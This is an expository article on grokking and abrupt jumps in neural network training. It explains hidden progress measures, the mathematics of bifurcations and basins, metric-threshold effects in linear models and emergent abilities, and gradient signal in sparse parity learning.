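# Gradual Hidden Progress Behind Sudden Jumps in Neural Network Behavior, and Whether Such Jumps Are Bifurcations

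## Sudden jumps, progress measures and bifurcations: the terms

Neural networks sometimes show no visible improvement for a long stretch of training, which researchers call a plateau, and then improve abruptly. Quantities measured inside the same networks often change gradually the whole time, even during the plateau. Researchers have borrowed several names for the jump from other sciences, including phase transition, emergence and bifurcation. "Bifurcation" has an exact definition in mathematics, which a jump in a training curve may or may not meet.

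In *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a small transformer (the type of network behind current language models) to add two numbers modulo 113, which means adding them and keeping the remainder after division by 113. They used 30% of the 12,769 possible sums for training, making 40,000 passes over them, and tested the network on the rest. It soon answered every training sum correctly, but its accuracy on the unseen sums stayed low until about pass 10,000 and then climbed to nearly 100%. A sharp rise in accuracy on unseen examples, long after the network has fitted its training examples, is called grokking.

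Nanda and colleagues also found that the finished network does its sums by building answers almost entirely from waves at five frequencies. They deleted those waves from the network's output at every stage of training and measured how badly it did on the training sums. This number, the excluded loss, rises between about pass 1,400 and about pass 9,400, so the network must depend on the waves more and more. Over the same 8,000 passes, its results with the waves left in hardly change on either training sums or unseen sums.

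### What happens in training

A neural network is a formula with many adjustable numbers, called weights. The network just described has a little over 200,000. Training means adjusting the weights in small steps so that the formula's outputs come closer to the right answers.

The loss measures how wrong the outputs are. For a network that assigns a probability to each possible answer, the usual loss is minus the natural logarithm of the probability given to the correct one. A probability of 1% gives a loss of 4.6, 50% gives 0.69, and 99% gives about 0.01. Accuracy is a cruder measure, the share of examples on which the correct answer gets the highest probability. A network can raise the probability of the correct answer from 1% to 40% without any gain in accuracy if a wrong answer still has a higher probability.

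Gradient descent is the standard way of taking the steps. The gradient of the loss gives, for each weight, the rate at which the loss would change if that weight alone went up a little. The algorithm moves every weight a short way in the direction that lowers the loss, then computes the gradient afresh and repeats. Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022), in *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*, write the rule in a form equivalent to

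$$\theta_{t+1} = (1-\lambda)\,\theta_t - \eta\,\nabla L(\theta_t).$$

Here $\theta_t$ is the list of all weights after $t$ steps, $L$ is the loss and $\nabla L$ is its gradient. The learning rate $\eta$ sets the step size. The factor $(1-\lambda)$ applies weight decay, which shrinks each weight by a small fraction at every step, so a weight stays large only if the gradient keeps restoring it. In the modular-addition experiments on grokking, networks trained with less weight decay took much longer to generalize, and those trained without weight decay or any other regularization never did.

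In most training, the algorithm estimates the gradient from a small random batch of examples, because using all of them at every step would take too much computation. This makes the steps noisy. Nanda and colleagues used the whole training set at every step, so nothing in the run was random after they had drawn the starting weights.

### Training as motion under a rule

The update rule invites a comparison with mechanics. Farid (2026), in *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems*, describes training as a dynamical system whose state is the list of weights and whose clock ticks once per optimizer step. For small steps the motion resembles that of a marble in thick syrup, sliding down a landscape whose height is the loss. (Popular optimizers such as Adam also keep running averages of past gradients, and these belong to the state as well.)

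The state changes during training according to a rule set by the data, the loss function, the learning rate and the strength of weight decay. Any of these that a researcher can vary is a control parameter. The number of steps taken so far is the system's time, not a control parameter. Most of the confusion about bifurcations in training comes from mixing up time and control parameters. This is easy to do in real training because, as Farid notes, learning-rate schedules and changing data alter the rule while the state is changing.

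An equilibrium is a state that the rule does not change. It is stable if the system returns to it after a small push, and unstable if some small pushes send the system further away. One of Farid's examples has a single weight $u$ and the loss $(u^2-1)^2/4$, whose graph has two valleys, at $u=-1$ and $u=1$, with a hump between them at $u=0$. The slope is zero at all three points, so all three are equilibria, but only the valley floors are stable.

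An attractor is a state, or a set of states, that nearby states approach over time. Mathematicians have never fully agreed on a general definition; Milnor (1985) noted the lack of agreement in *On the Concept of Attractor* before proposing his own. The differences don't matter for stable equilibria. The basin of an attractor is the set of starting points that end up there. The Santa Fe Institute's glossary entry *basin of attraction* compares it to a drainage basin, where all surface water runs to the same low point. In the two-valley example, every positive starting value leads to $u=1$ and every negative one to $u=-1$.

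With two or more weights there can also be saddles, which are equilibria that attract along some directions and repel along others. The loss around a saddle is shaped like a mountain pass. For example, the origin is a saddle if $x$ shrinks at a rate equal to its size and $y$ grows at a rate equal to its size. If $y$ starts at one thousandth, it takes about 6.9 units of time to reach 1, and if it starts at one millionth, it takes 13.8. On a plot with linear axes, $y$ looks flat for most of that time and then shoots up, although it grows by the same factor in every unit of time. A plateau followed by a jump can therefore happen without any change in the equilibria.

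### What counts as a bifurcation

A bifurcation is a change in the number, type or stability of a system's equilibria (or of its other lasting patterns of motion, such as cycles) as a control parameter varies. Moehlis (2001), in the tutorial *Bifurcations*, puts it loosely as a qualitative change in the dynamics. The simplest case, and the one that people usually have in mind when they talk of tipping points, is the saddle-node bifurcation:

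$$\frac{dx}{dt} = r + x^2.$$

The state is $x$ and the control parameter is $r$. Equilibria are the values of $x$ at which the right-hand side is zero. When $r$ is negative, there are two, at $x=-\sqrt{-r}$ and $x=+\sqrt{-r}$. The lower one is stable because the rate is positive just below it, which pushes $x$ up, and negative just above it, which pushes $x$ down. The upper one is unstable. For $r=-1$ they are at $-1$ and $1$, and for $r=-0.01$ they are at $-0.1$ and $0.1$. They merge at $r=0$. For positive $r$ there are no equilibria, and $x$ rises without bound from any starting point. According to the Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Saddle-node bifurcation*, any smooth system that meets two mild conditions looks like this one near the point where a stable and an unstable equilibrium collide, up to a change of sign and coordinates.

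The equation also produces plateaus. If $r=0.01$, just past the bifurcation, and $x$ starts far below zero, no equilibrium stops $x$ from rising, but it rises at a rate of only about 0.01 near $x=0$. Going from far below zero to far above it takes $\pi/\sqrt{r}$, or about 31 units of time, and $x$ spends about 29 of them between $-1$ and $1$. Farid, following common usage, calls this slow region the "ghost" of the vanished pair of equilibria and cites work that traces abrupt learning in recurrent networks to such a ghost. Although $x$ increases throughout, a score that registers only large values of $x$ would stay flat and then jump. No bifurcation happens during this run, because the control parameter $r$ stays at 0.01. The bifurcation is at $r=0$, and finding it requires comparing runs at different values of $r$.

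The pitchfork bifurcation arises in systems with a mirror symmetry. Yang (2026), in *Feature Lottery?*, writes it as

$$\frac{d\varepsilon}{dt} = (\beta-\beta_c)\,\varepsilon - \alpha\varepsilon^3,$$

with $\alpha$ positive and a noise term added. Below the critical value $\beta_c$ the symmetric state $\varepsilon=0$ is the only equilibrium, and it is stable. Above $\beta_c$ it becomes unstable, and two new stable states appear on either side of it. Yang attaches a simple clustering model to a network during training, as a passive probe, and computes from the network's internal activity the moment at which the probe's undivided state loses stability. In a grokking run that moment came within about 40 steps, while test accuracy first moved after more than 8,000. Even with a true bifurcation, then, the visible change can come very much later, because the departure from an equilibrium that has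 only just become unstable starts from almost nothing. One should bear in mind that the equilibrium in question belongs to the probe. The result does not by itself establish that the weights of the network underwent a bifurcation.

In *A phase diagram for training and inference in language models*, Song, Li and colleagues (2026) follow a document's internal representation from one layer of a network to the next. The state is two numbers, which measure how far the document stands apart from other documents and how many directions its words spread over, and the layer index serves as time. The training step is the control parameter, because every update to the weights changes the rule for getting from layer to layer. They fitted an average force to these paths near a central reference point. In 156 runs with random weights the force had the form of a saddle, whereas in eight trained models it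 attracted from every direction. A change of type as a parameter varies meets the definition of a bifurcation, with the reservation that the theory of equilibria concerns motion that goes on indefinitely and real models have only a few dozen layers (28 to 48 here). It would be a bifurcation of the pass through the layers, and whether the motion of the weights during training has one would remain open.

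A bifurcation in training itself requires a control parameter of the training process, which in the two-valley example is the learning rate $\eta$. When $\eta$ is small, gradient descent settles at the bottom of a valley. Once $\eta$ exceeds 1, a step from near the bottom lands farther away on the other side, so the bottom is no longer stable. Just above 1, the weight alternates between two points on either side of the bottom. Farid calls a sudden spike in the loss a bifurcation only when a parameter can be shown to cross a stability threshold.

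### Two definitions of a progress measure

The phrase "progress measure" for networks like these comes from Barak and colleagues. They meant a single number, computed from the training algorithm's state, that predicts how long training will take to succeed. One example is the largest change in any single weight since the start of training. They tracked it in networks learning a parity task (deciding whether the number of negative entries among a few hidden positions is odd or even), where it showed the weights moving gradually while the error stayed flat.

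Nanda and colleagues redefined "hidden progress measure" as a metric that precedes the jump, is causally linked to it, and varies more smoothly than the behavior does. They designed two metrics to fit this definition, one of which was the excluded loss.

Predicting a jump and causing it are different properties, and a quantity can have one without the other. Suppose that in every run of some experiment the overall size of the weights falls along the same curve, and the jump always comes when that size reaches a certain value. The size of the weights then predicts the jump and meets Barak and colleagues' definition, even if forcing it down early would not bring the jump forward. Or suppose a circuit grows gradually and produces the new behavior, but the timing of the jump depends mostly on how fast weight decay removes what the network had memorized. The size of the circuit would meet Nanda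 and colleagues' definition but predict the timing poorly. Nanda and colleagues concede something close to this about their own measures, which made the jump intelligible afterwards but gave no general way to predict when it would come.

Taken literally, the predictive definition also counts the time left until the jump as a perfect progress measure when training involves no noise and the training rule stays the same. Under those conditions, the weights at any moment determine everything that follows, so the time left is a function of the weights. However, computing it would mean running the training to the end. A practical progress measure should take little compute to calculate from the current weights and still be informative about the future.

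A later survey, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), defines a progress measure as a number defined on a model's internals that varies continuously as a mechanism forms. It adds that researchers usually derive the measure from the finished network and then apply it to earlier stages. This definition still requires smooth change but no longer requires the measure to forecast the jump. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, sets a stricter requirement for theories of such jumps, which should predict both the time of the jump and the curve of hidden progress.

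All these versions involve a number, computed from the inside of the network, that changes before the visible behavior does. The number is supposed to track an internal quantity called the latent variable. In modular addition, the number is the excluded loss and the latent variable is, roughly, how far the network has built its wave-based method of adding. The two may not change at the same time, just as a thermometer can lag behind the temperature of a room.

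### Three things a jump can be

A threshold crossing occurs when a latent variable passes the value at which a score or a behavior changes. Suppose $x$ starts at 0 and approaches 1 at a rate equal to the distance remaining, and a test result changes from "fail" to "pass" once $x$ exceeds 0.9. The result changes abruptly at about time 2.3, although $x$ changes smoothly. The system has one equilibrium throughout, at $x=1$, and the state is always inside its basin of attraction.

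A basin crossing occurs when something pushes the state out of one attractor's basin and into another's while both attractors persist. This is impossible under a fixed rule with no noise, because a state in a basin then stays in it by definition. Ersoy and Wiesner (2026), in *Noise-Driven Escape from Metastable Phases explains Grokking in Deep Neural Networks*, deliberately produced a crossing in a network of 170 weights, simple enough that they could calculate its equilibria. The network reached its best solution in about 10 passes through the data when it started from random weights. When it started in a poorer stable state under the same settings, it stayed there for about 5,500 passes before noise from the random batches carried it over the barrier and it escaped abruptly. When they reduced the learning rate, and with it the noise, the logarithm of the waiting time increased linearly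 with the inverse of the learning rate, as the physics of noise-driven escape predicts.

A bifurcation changes the attractors themselves, and the same network also has one. Ersoy and Wiesner show that when they raise the strength of regularization (a penalty on large weights, which amounts to weight decay in plain gradient descent) past a critical value, a stable solution and a neighboring saddle merge and vanish, as in the equation $r+x^2$. A network at that solution must then leave it, even without noise. The control parameter is the strength of the penalty, which must change for the bifurcation to occur.

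Climate science classifies abrupt changes in a similar way. *Tipping points in open systems* (Ashwin, Wieczorek and colleagues, 2011) distinguishes three kinds of tipping: tipping caused by a bifurcation, tipping caused by noise, and tipping caused by a parameter changing so fast that the state fails to keep up with a moving attractor, even though the attractor never loses stability. This third kind can also leave a state in the wrong basin, and a learning-rate schedule could in principle do that to a network. The scheme does not include threshold crossings, so a system that moves smoothly toward its only attractor has not tipped, even if its result on a pass-or-fail test changes abruptly.

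Writing on grokking sometimes conflates bifurcations with entry into a new basin. *Low-Dimensional and Transversely Curved Optimization Dynamics in Grokking* (2026), for example, describes weight decay as driving training "through a bifurcation into the generalizing basin". With constant weight decay, a training run does not pass through a bifurcation of its own update rule, and it needs noise or a change in the rule to enter a new basin. The description could still hold if some weights drift slowly while others adjust quickly. The slow weights can then be treated as a control parameter for the fast ones, whose dynamics may go through a bifurcation during an ordinary run. Showing this requires finding such a split between slow and fast weights and checking the equilibria on either side of the bifurcation. The paper calls its account an analogy and reports that its geometric signals could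 not be used to predict which runs would grok.

Researchers have studied hidden progress most closely in sparse parity, modular addition and the formation of induction heads, which are components of language models that find an earlier occurrence of the current word and copy what came after it. In all three, some internal quantity moves gradually before or during a sudden change in behavior. This gradual movement alone is not enough to tell whether the change is a threshold crossing, a basin crossing or a bifurcation, because $x$ rises just as steadily toward a single, permanent equilibrium as it does past the ghost of two equilibria that have vanished.

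## Linear models: when the scoring rule makes the jump

Grokking also happens in models simple enough to solve on paper. Levi, Beck and Bar Sinai (2023), in *Grokking in Linear Estimators*, studied a linear model, which multiplies each input number by a weight and adds up the results. Its accuracy on unseen examples rises long after its accuracy on the training examples, even though a linear model cannot build a circuit or discover a rule. The late rise occurs when the model crosses a threshold created by the way they scored its answers.

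### A linear student and a linear teacher

The "teacher" is a fixed list of $d$ random weights. The "student" has the same form but starts from different random weights and learns to reproduce the teacher's outputs from $N$ training examples. The inputs are independent random numbers from a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution, and the loss is the average squared difference between the student's and teacher's outputs.

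Let $D$ be the list of differences between the student's weights and the teacher's. When the steps are small, gradient descent without weight decay follows

$$\frac{dD}{dt} = -2\eta\,\Sigma D,$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\Sigma$ is a matrix that records how much the training inputs vary in each direction. The equation splits into $d$ separate ones. Along a direction in which the training inputs have variance $\nu_i$, an initial difference $g_i$ shrinks as $e^{-2\eta\nu_i t}$, so the losses on training and unseen examples are

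$$L_{\text{train}} = \sum_i \nu_i\, g_i^2\, e^{-4\eta\nu_i t}, \qquad L_{\text{test}} = \sum_i g_i^2\, e^{-4\eta\nu_i t}.$$

The training and test losses differ only by the factor $\nu_i$ in the training loss. By chance, the training inputs vary little in some directions. The student learns those directions slowly, and mistakes there hardly affect the training loss. Unseen inputs vary equally in every direction, so the same mistakes have full weight in the test loss, which therefore falls later.

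The length of the lag depends mainly on the ratio $\rho = d/N$. When $d$ and $N$ are large, the variances lie between $(1-\sqrt\rho)^2$ and $(1+\sqrt\rho)^2$. For $\rho=0.9$ that means between 0.0026 and 3.8, so the student learns the slowest direction about 1,400 times more slowly than the fastest. Late in training both losses shrink at the rate of the slowest direction, with the test loss larger by a factor of $1/(1-\sqrt\rho)^2$. The delay is the time that the test loss needs to make up this factor:

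$$\Delta t \approx \frac{\ln\!\big(1/(1-\sqrt\rho)\big)}{2\eta\,(1-\sqrt\rho)^2}.$$

With a learning rate of 0.01, the formula gives about 700 steps for $\rho=0.5$ and about 56,000 for $\rho=0.9$, and the delay grows without limit as $\rho$ approaches 1. If there are more weights than examples, the training inputs do not vary in some directions. The student never learns those directions without weight decay, and the test loss levels off above zero.

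So far there is only a loss, which has no right or wrong answers. To get an accuracy, Levi and colleagues counted an output as correct if it fell within a tolerance $\delta$ of the teacher's. (They state the condition for the squared error, so their tolerance is $\delta^2$.) The errors have a Gaussian distribution with standard deviation $s=\sqrt{L}$, and the share that falls within the tolerance is

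$$\text{accuracy} = \operatorname{erf}\!\left(\frac{\delta}{s\sqrt2}\right),$$

where erf is the error function, a standard S-shaped curve.

For $\rho=0.9$, a learning rate of 0.01 and a tolerance of about 0.03, training accuracy in the late-time solution reaches 95% after roughly 2,400 steps. Test accuracy is about 17% at that point, passes 50% near step 11,000 and reaches 95% near step 23,000. This delay of about 20,000 steps is shorter than the formula's 56,000 because the formula holds only for extremely small tolerances. With a tolerance ten times smaller, training accuracy reaches 95% near step 18,000 and test accuracy near step 56,000, even though the weights at every step are exactly the same.

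Larger starting weights have a similar effect because they multiply both losses by the same factor, which is equivalent to tightening the tolerance. Adding outputs slows the student's learning, which lengthens the delay, but beyond a certain number of outputs the accuracy hardly depends on the loss and the delay shrinks again.

Levi and colleagues conclude that grokking in this model is "an artifact of the definition of accuracy" and involves no transition from memorization to understanding. The equations support this conclusion. The tolerance does not appear in the rule that updates the weights, and when there are more examples than weights, that rule has a single equilibrium, at $D=0$, which the student approaches from the first step. Levi and colleagues also found that the same formulas, once rescaled, approximate some two-layer networks, including one with a nonlinear activation function.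 This does not show that the transformers in which researchers first saw grokking behave the same way.

### A jump from a constant rate of improvement

The effect of the tolerance is easier to see when the error shrinks at a single rate. Suppose $s$ starts at 1,000 times the tolerance and falls exponentially with time constant $\tau$, shrinking by a factor of about 2.7 in each interval $\tau$.

| Time (in units of $\tau$) | Error $s$ divided by tolerance | Accuracy | Accuracy with a tolerance ten times tighter |
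|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 0.1% | 0.01% |
| 2 | 135 | 0.6% | 0.06% |
| 4 | 18 | 4% | 0.4% |
| 5 | 6.7 | 12% | 1% |
| 6 | 2.5 | 31% | 3% |
| 7 | 0.91 | 73% | 9% |
| 8 | 0.34 | 99.7% | 23% |
| 9 | 0.12 | 100% | 58% |
| 10 | 0.05 | 100% | 97% |

Accuracy stays below 10% until about $4.8\tau$ and passes 90% at about $7.4\tau$, while the error shrinks at the same proportional rate throughout. Tightening the tolerance tenfold delays the whole climb by $2.3\tau$, the time the error takes to shrink by a factor of ten. The climb from 10% to 90% still takes about $2.6\tau$, but it looks more abrupt because it follows a longer plateau.

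Accuracy also grows by a factor of about 2.7 in each interval during the plateau, but from a tiny starting value. With only 100 test questions, an accuracy of 0.6% would usually show up as zero.

### Changing only the score

The example suggests testing real networks by scoring the same saved weights in a different way. If the jump moves or spreads out, at least part of its abruptness comes from the scoring rule. In the example, plotting the logarithm of the error instead of the accuracy turns the jump into a straight line.

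The change has to affect how individual answers are scored. Kataria (2026), in *Quantifying the Memorization-to-Generalization Transition*, trained small networks on modular addition and division in 384 configurations and defined the moment of grokking as the first step with test accuracy above 95%. Moving this pass mark anywhere between 85% and 99% changed the results only slightly. Doubling the share of examples used for training cut the time to grokking by a factor of about 4.4 with the 85% pass mark and 3.7 with the 99% one. This supports the scaling law but is little evidence of where the jump comes from. In the tolerance example, the same change of pass mark moves the jump only from $7.3\tau$ to $7.9\tau$, even though the jump is entirely due to the tolerance.

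Changing the score can remove the abruptness of an improvement without removing the delay between training and test performance. *To Grok Grokking* (Xu, Vardi and Safran, 2026) proves that such a delay occurs in linear models with more weights than examples, trained with weight decay, when performance is measured only by squared loss. The training examples determine one part of the model's weights, and gradient descent fits that part quickly. The examples do not constrain the rest, which only weight decay can remove. Halving the weight decay therefore roughly doubles the time before the test loss falls, while the training loss falls about as early as before.

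However, the test loss need not fall suddenly. In their simplest case, where the correct output is always zero, the test loss that remains after the early fit shrinks by the same tiny fraction at every step. Their plots, like many in this field, use a logarithmic time axis, which stretches early times and compresses later ones. This makes a steady exponential decline look like a plateau followed by a drop.

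In *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks*, Miller, O'Neill and Bui (2023) used a different threshold with another linear model. They trained a linear regression on two examples, with starting weights that favored irrelevant inputs, and classified its outputs by sign. Validation accuracy (accuracy on held-out examples) caught up with training accuracy only after a long delay. They saw no grokking without weight decay. They count both gradual and sharp transitions as grokking, so a transition they call grokking may not have been abrupt.

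### Measuring how sharp a jump is

To compare jumps, researchers need a number for sharpness as well as one for timing. Miller, Gleeson and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Sharpness in Grokking*, fit an S-shaped curve to both the training and the validation accuracy:

$$A(t) = a\,\operatorname{erf}\big(k\,(t-t^*)\big) + b.$$

The constants $a$ and $b$ set the height of the curve, $t^*$ is the time at which accuracy is halfway up, and $k$ measures how steep the climb is. The slope at the midpoint gives an absolute measure of sharpness, and $k$ for the validation curve divided by $k$ for the training curve gives a relative one. Fitting the whole curve makes both measures less sensitive to noise than reading them off at a single step.

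They applied this to Levi and colleagues' linear model and to a small network that learned parity with irrelevant random bits added to its inputs. In both, jumps with longer delays relative to the training time were less sharp by either measure. They note that if delayed jumps were S-shaped everywhere, that might suggest a thresholding mechanism like the one in the linear model. This would be weak evidence, though, since many processes produce S-shaped curves. Also, in the tolerance example, the slope at the midpoint is the same for every tolerance and only $t^*$ changes, so measuring sharpness alone would miss the influence of the score.

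*A Group Theoretic Analysis of the Symmetries Underlying Base Addition* (2025) uses a similar method for recurrent networks that learn to add multi-digit numbers. It fits a sigmoid, another S-shaped curve, to test accuracy and calls the midpoint the "critical point", a term that in physics refers to a phase transition. The midpoint is only a parameter of the fitted curve, and a good fit does not imply that the equilibria of training change.

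### Emergent abilities and the choice of metric

There is a similar dispute about large language models. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022) defines an emergent ability as one that larger models have and smaller models lack, so that nobody could predict it by extrapolating from the smaller ones. Plots of these abilities have model size or training compute on the horizontal axis, and each point is usually a different model, whereas plots of grokking follow one model over the course of training.

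Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that many of these jumps come from the metric. Suppose a model gets each token (a word or piece of a word) right with probability $p$, and an answer counts as correct only if all $k$ tokens are right. If the errors are independent, the accuracy is $p^k$. For a five-token answer, raising $p$ from 0.5 to 0.9 raises the accuracy from 3% to 59%. Over the same range, the expected number of wrong tokens, $k(1-p)$, falls linearly from 2.5 to 0.5.

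They tested this on arithmetic with the GPT-3 family. Accuracy on answers of four or five digits jumped with model size, but the number of wrong tokens in the same outputs fell smoothly. With more test questions, they found that even the small models did better than chance, which is consistent with the tiny accuracies on the plateau in the tolerance example. They also examined claims of emergence on BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests for language models. Over 92% of the claimed abilities appeared under just two metrics, one requiring an exact match and the other giving credit only if the correct option had the highest probability. Finally, they created a jump on purpose in image-compression networks whose reconstruction error fell smoothly with size. They counted an image as reconstructed only if its squared error was below a cutoff, nearly the same scoring rule as Levi and colleagues'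 tolerance.

To find candidates for emergence on BIG-Bench, Schaeffer and colleagues used an "emergence score" that divides the total rise by the typical step between neighboring measurements. If most of the measurements are on the plateau, the typical step is tiny and the score is high, whatever the shape of the rise. They say that their results do not rule out emergent abilities in language models.

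In his blog essay *Emergent abilities and grokking* (Windows on Theory, 2023), Boaz Barak, one of the researchers behind the parity experiments, compares a model to an athlete whose jumps get steadily higher but whose chance of clearing a one-meter hurdle rises sharply. He does not think that all emergence is a mirage, however, because many real tasks require a long chain of correct steps, and one mistake can ruin the result. People also don't always know how to break a task into steps before someone has solved it, so a smooth metric may exist in principle but be unavailable to forecasters. This is a good reason to take the jump in usefulness seriously, but it does not mean that something changed suddenly inside the model.

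In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) looked for jumps that persist under a smoother metric. They compared models by their loss on the training text instead of their size. On MMLU, a four-option multiple-choice exam, accuracy stayed near 25% until this loss fell to about 2.2. The probability given to the correct option, which is a smoother measure than accuracy, showed the same threshold. Below that loss, performance improved gradually, so the result supports a plateau with a definite end more than a sudden jump.

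Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, repeated training many times with different random seeds. In one experiment, they reset the last layers of a language model to random values and trained 80 copies on the same mixture of news and exam questions. The results fell into two separate clusters, which remained when they used a continuous loss, so scoring alone cannot have produced them. The share of successful runs can rise gradually with model size, but a researcher who trains only one model of each size may see a sudden jump when the runs switch from the failing cluster to the successful one.

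By contrast, a re-analysis of thousands of models from public leaderboards found no sharp transition on any of twelve benchmarks, according to the survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025). But the re-analysis compared finished models, and combining models trained in different ways could hide jumps that happen within individual training runs. Barez and colleagues conclude that the choice of metric explains some but not all reported cases, and that it is still unclear which jumps in behavior reflect a change of mechanism.

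### When the loss drops too

The most direct replies follow single training runs. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports simultaneous breaks in several continuous statistics of a model's text, such as word length and vocabulary. In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026), Baherwani, Chen and colleagues tracked the probability that language models gave to the correct next token on tasks such as continuing a repeated sequence. It stayed very small, then rose sharply between two consecutive saved copies of the model. When they transplanted attention patterns (which determine what earlier text a model draws on) from the later copy into the earlier one, the earlier copy immediately gained most of the new ability.

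A continuous metric can still exaggerate a jump. If the loss on the correct token falls steadily from 10 to 0, the token's probability, which depends exponentially on the loss, stays below 5% for the first 70% of the decline. Baherwani and colleagues' evidence from a synthetic task is therefore stronger, because there they plotted the loss itself. They trained a one-layer transformer to compute 16 output bits, each the parity of three input bits. Its total loss had long plateaus separated by sharp drops, and each drop came when the network learned one of the outputs.

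The scoring rule cannot fully explain the jumps in sparse parity and modular addition, because the loss also drops sharply in sparse parity and, on unseen sums, in modular addition. In Levi and colleagues' model, the error shrinks throughout training and only the accuracy has a threshold. A network learning parity, however, goes through a long period in which even its loss barely falls.

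## Sparse parity: a proof that progress continues during the plateau

In the sparse parity task, a network receives $n$ random bits, each $+1$ or $-1$, and must output the product of $k$ particular bits that are not identified in advance. Barak and colleagues chose it because theorists already understood how hard it is for methods like gradient descent. They trained many kinds of networks on it and proved, for one simplified network, that the relevant weights grow throughout a long period in which the error hardly changes.

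### Why a partly correct guess earns nothing

Let $S$ be the set of $k$ relevant positions. The correct label is

$$y = \prod_{i \in S} x_i,$$

which is $+1$ if an even number of the relevant bits are $-1$, and $-1$ otherwise.

Suppose the relevant positions are 1, 2 and 3, and a learner guesses 1, 2 and 4. Multiplying the true label by the guessed one gives $x_1x_2x_3 \cdot x_1x_2x_4 = x_3x_4$, because every bit squared is 1. This product is $+1$ half the time, so the guess is right on half of all inputs. A guess with no correct positions also scores 50%. With $n=50$ and $k=3$ there are 19,600 possible sets, and all 19,599 wrong ones have 50% accuracy. A learner that tries sets one at a time therefore can't tell from its accuracy whether it is getting closer to the correct set.

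Each example rules out about half of the wrong sets, so 20 examples usually leave only the right one. If the labels have no errors, Gaussian elimination (the textbook method for solving linear equations) finds the set quickly. But gradient descent learns from noisy averages over examples. For any method of this type, the number of averages it uses, divided by the square of the error allowed in each, must be at least of order $n^k$.

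### Fifteen kinds of network

Barak and colleagues tested 15 configurations. Six were networks with one hidden layer of 10, 100 or 1,000 neurons, eight were single neurons with unusual activation functions such as a sine wave, and one multiplied $k$ weighted sums together. Every training step used new random examples, so the networks could not memorize them and there was no gap between training and test performance.

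They tried $n=10$, 20 and 30 with $k=2$, 3 and 4, using three loss functions, three types of random starting weights and batches of 1 to 1,024 examples. For every combination, at least a fifth of the 25 runs reached perfect accuracy on 8,192 test examples within 100,000 steps at one or more of four learning rates. The number of steps needed grew roughly as a power of $n$, with an exponent proportional to $k$. A small transformer also learned the task, though less reliably.

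In almost all configurations, the error stayed near 50% for a long time and then fell quickly. One possible explanation is that random batches shift the weights around until they happen to land near a solution, after which the network learns fast. If so, nothing useful would happen during the plateau.

### The case against random search

The scaling with $k$ is some evidence against this explanation. Random starting weights depend on all $n$ inputs, and the chance that they already resemble a parity of a few bits is exponentially small in $n$, so blind search through weight space should take exponentially long even for small $k$. However, a search that somehow tried only sets of size $k$ would also take about $n^k$ attempts, so the number of steps alone doesn't rule out blind search.

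The distribution of learning times is stronger evidence against random search. A random search is as likely to succeed on its first attempt as on any later one, so about 6.7% of searches should finish within a tenth of the median time, or 67,000 in a million runs. Barak and colleagues ran a million random trials and saw no successes near the start.

They also trained repeatedly from the same starting weights with different random batches. The learning times were similar and depended mostly on the starting weights. If training found the solution through a random search driven by batch noise, changing the batches should have changed the learning times more.

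In a third test, Barak and colleagues varied the network's width from one hidden neuron to three million, with $k=3$ and $n=30$, 40 and 50, and 1,000 runs in each setting. If each neuron searched independently, a thousand times as many neurons would find the answer about a thousand times sooner. Instead, the learning time leveled off at large widths. Extra neurons helped mainly by making very slow runs rarer.

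This last result applies to training with an unlimited supply of new examples. *Pareto Frontiers in Neural Feature Learning* (Edelman, Goel and colleagues, 2023) found that width does work as a parallel search when the dataset is limited. A wider network is more likely to contain a "lottery ticket" neuron, one whose starting weights let it find the relevant bits from fewer examples. Starting each neuron with only a few nonzero weights also helped.

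Singh, De Llanza and Buckley (2026), in *Representation Complexity Along Learning Trajectories*, derive a related trade-off for an idealized learner that receives noisy gradients and cannot change its hidden layer while the gradients it receives are zero. They measure width by how many different responses the neurons give, so near-duplicates hardly count. For a fixed $k$ and nonnegative starting weights, this effective width multiplied by the number of examples must reach about $n^{k-1}$, up to logarithmic factors, before the target becomes detectable. Width can therefore substitute for data, provided the added neurons respond differently from the existing ones. If the relevant bits are already known, the network needs only about $k$ neurons.

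Barak and colleagues also ruled out Gaussian elimination as the networks' method by flipping labels at random, which makes that method fail. With $n=50$ and $k=3$, a network of 100 neurons still found the relevant bits when 49% of the labels were flipped.

### The signal in the first gradient

If the network isn't searching blindly, the gradient must contain some information about which bits matter, even while the error is at 50%. Barak and colleagues found this information by looking at a single ReLU neuron, which outputs its weighted sum $w\cdot x$ if that is positive and zero otherwise. They started all its weights at 1 and used the correlation loss, $-y$ times the output, which is low when the output and the label tend to have the same sign.

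The gradient for the weight on bit $i$, averaged over all inputs, is

$$-\,\mathbb{E}\big[\,y\,x_i\,\mathbf{1}(x_1+\dots+x_n>0)\,\big],$$

where $\mathbf{1}(\cdot)$ is 1 if the condition holds and 0 if it doesn't. The condition says that most of the bits are $+1$, so the neuron is active exactly when a majority vote of the bits comes out positive.

If bit $i$ is relevant, $y$ already contains the factor $x_i$, so multiplying by $x_i$ cancels it and leaves a product of $k-1$ bits. If bit $i$ is irrelevant, multiplying by $x_i$ adds a factor and gives a product of $k+1$ bits. The gradient thus measures how strongly the majority vote correlates with the resulting product. When $k$ is small compared with $n$, the majority vote correlates more strongly with the shorter product.

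One can check this by counting for $n=5$ and $k=2$. There are 32 inputs, and the majority is positive in 16 of them. For a relevant bit, the remaining product is the other relevant bit, which is $+1$ in 11 of the 16 and $-1$ in 5, so the average over all inputs is $(11-5)/32 = 3/16$. For an irrelevant bit, the product has three factors and is $+1$ in 7 of the 16 and $-1$ in 9, so the average is $-1/16$. The first step of gradient descent therefore raises both relevant weights by $3/16$ of the learning rate and lowers the three irrelevant ones by $1/16$.

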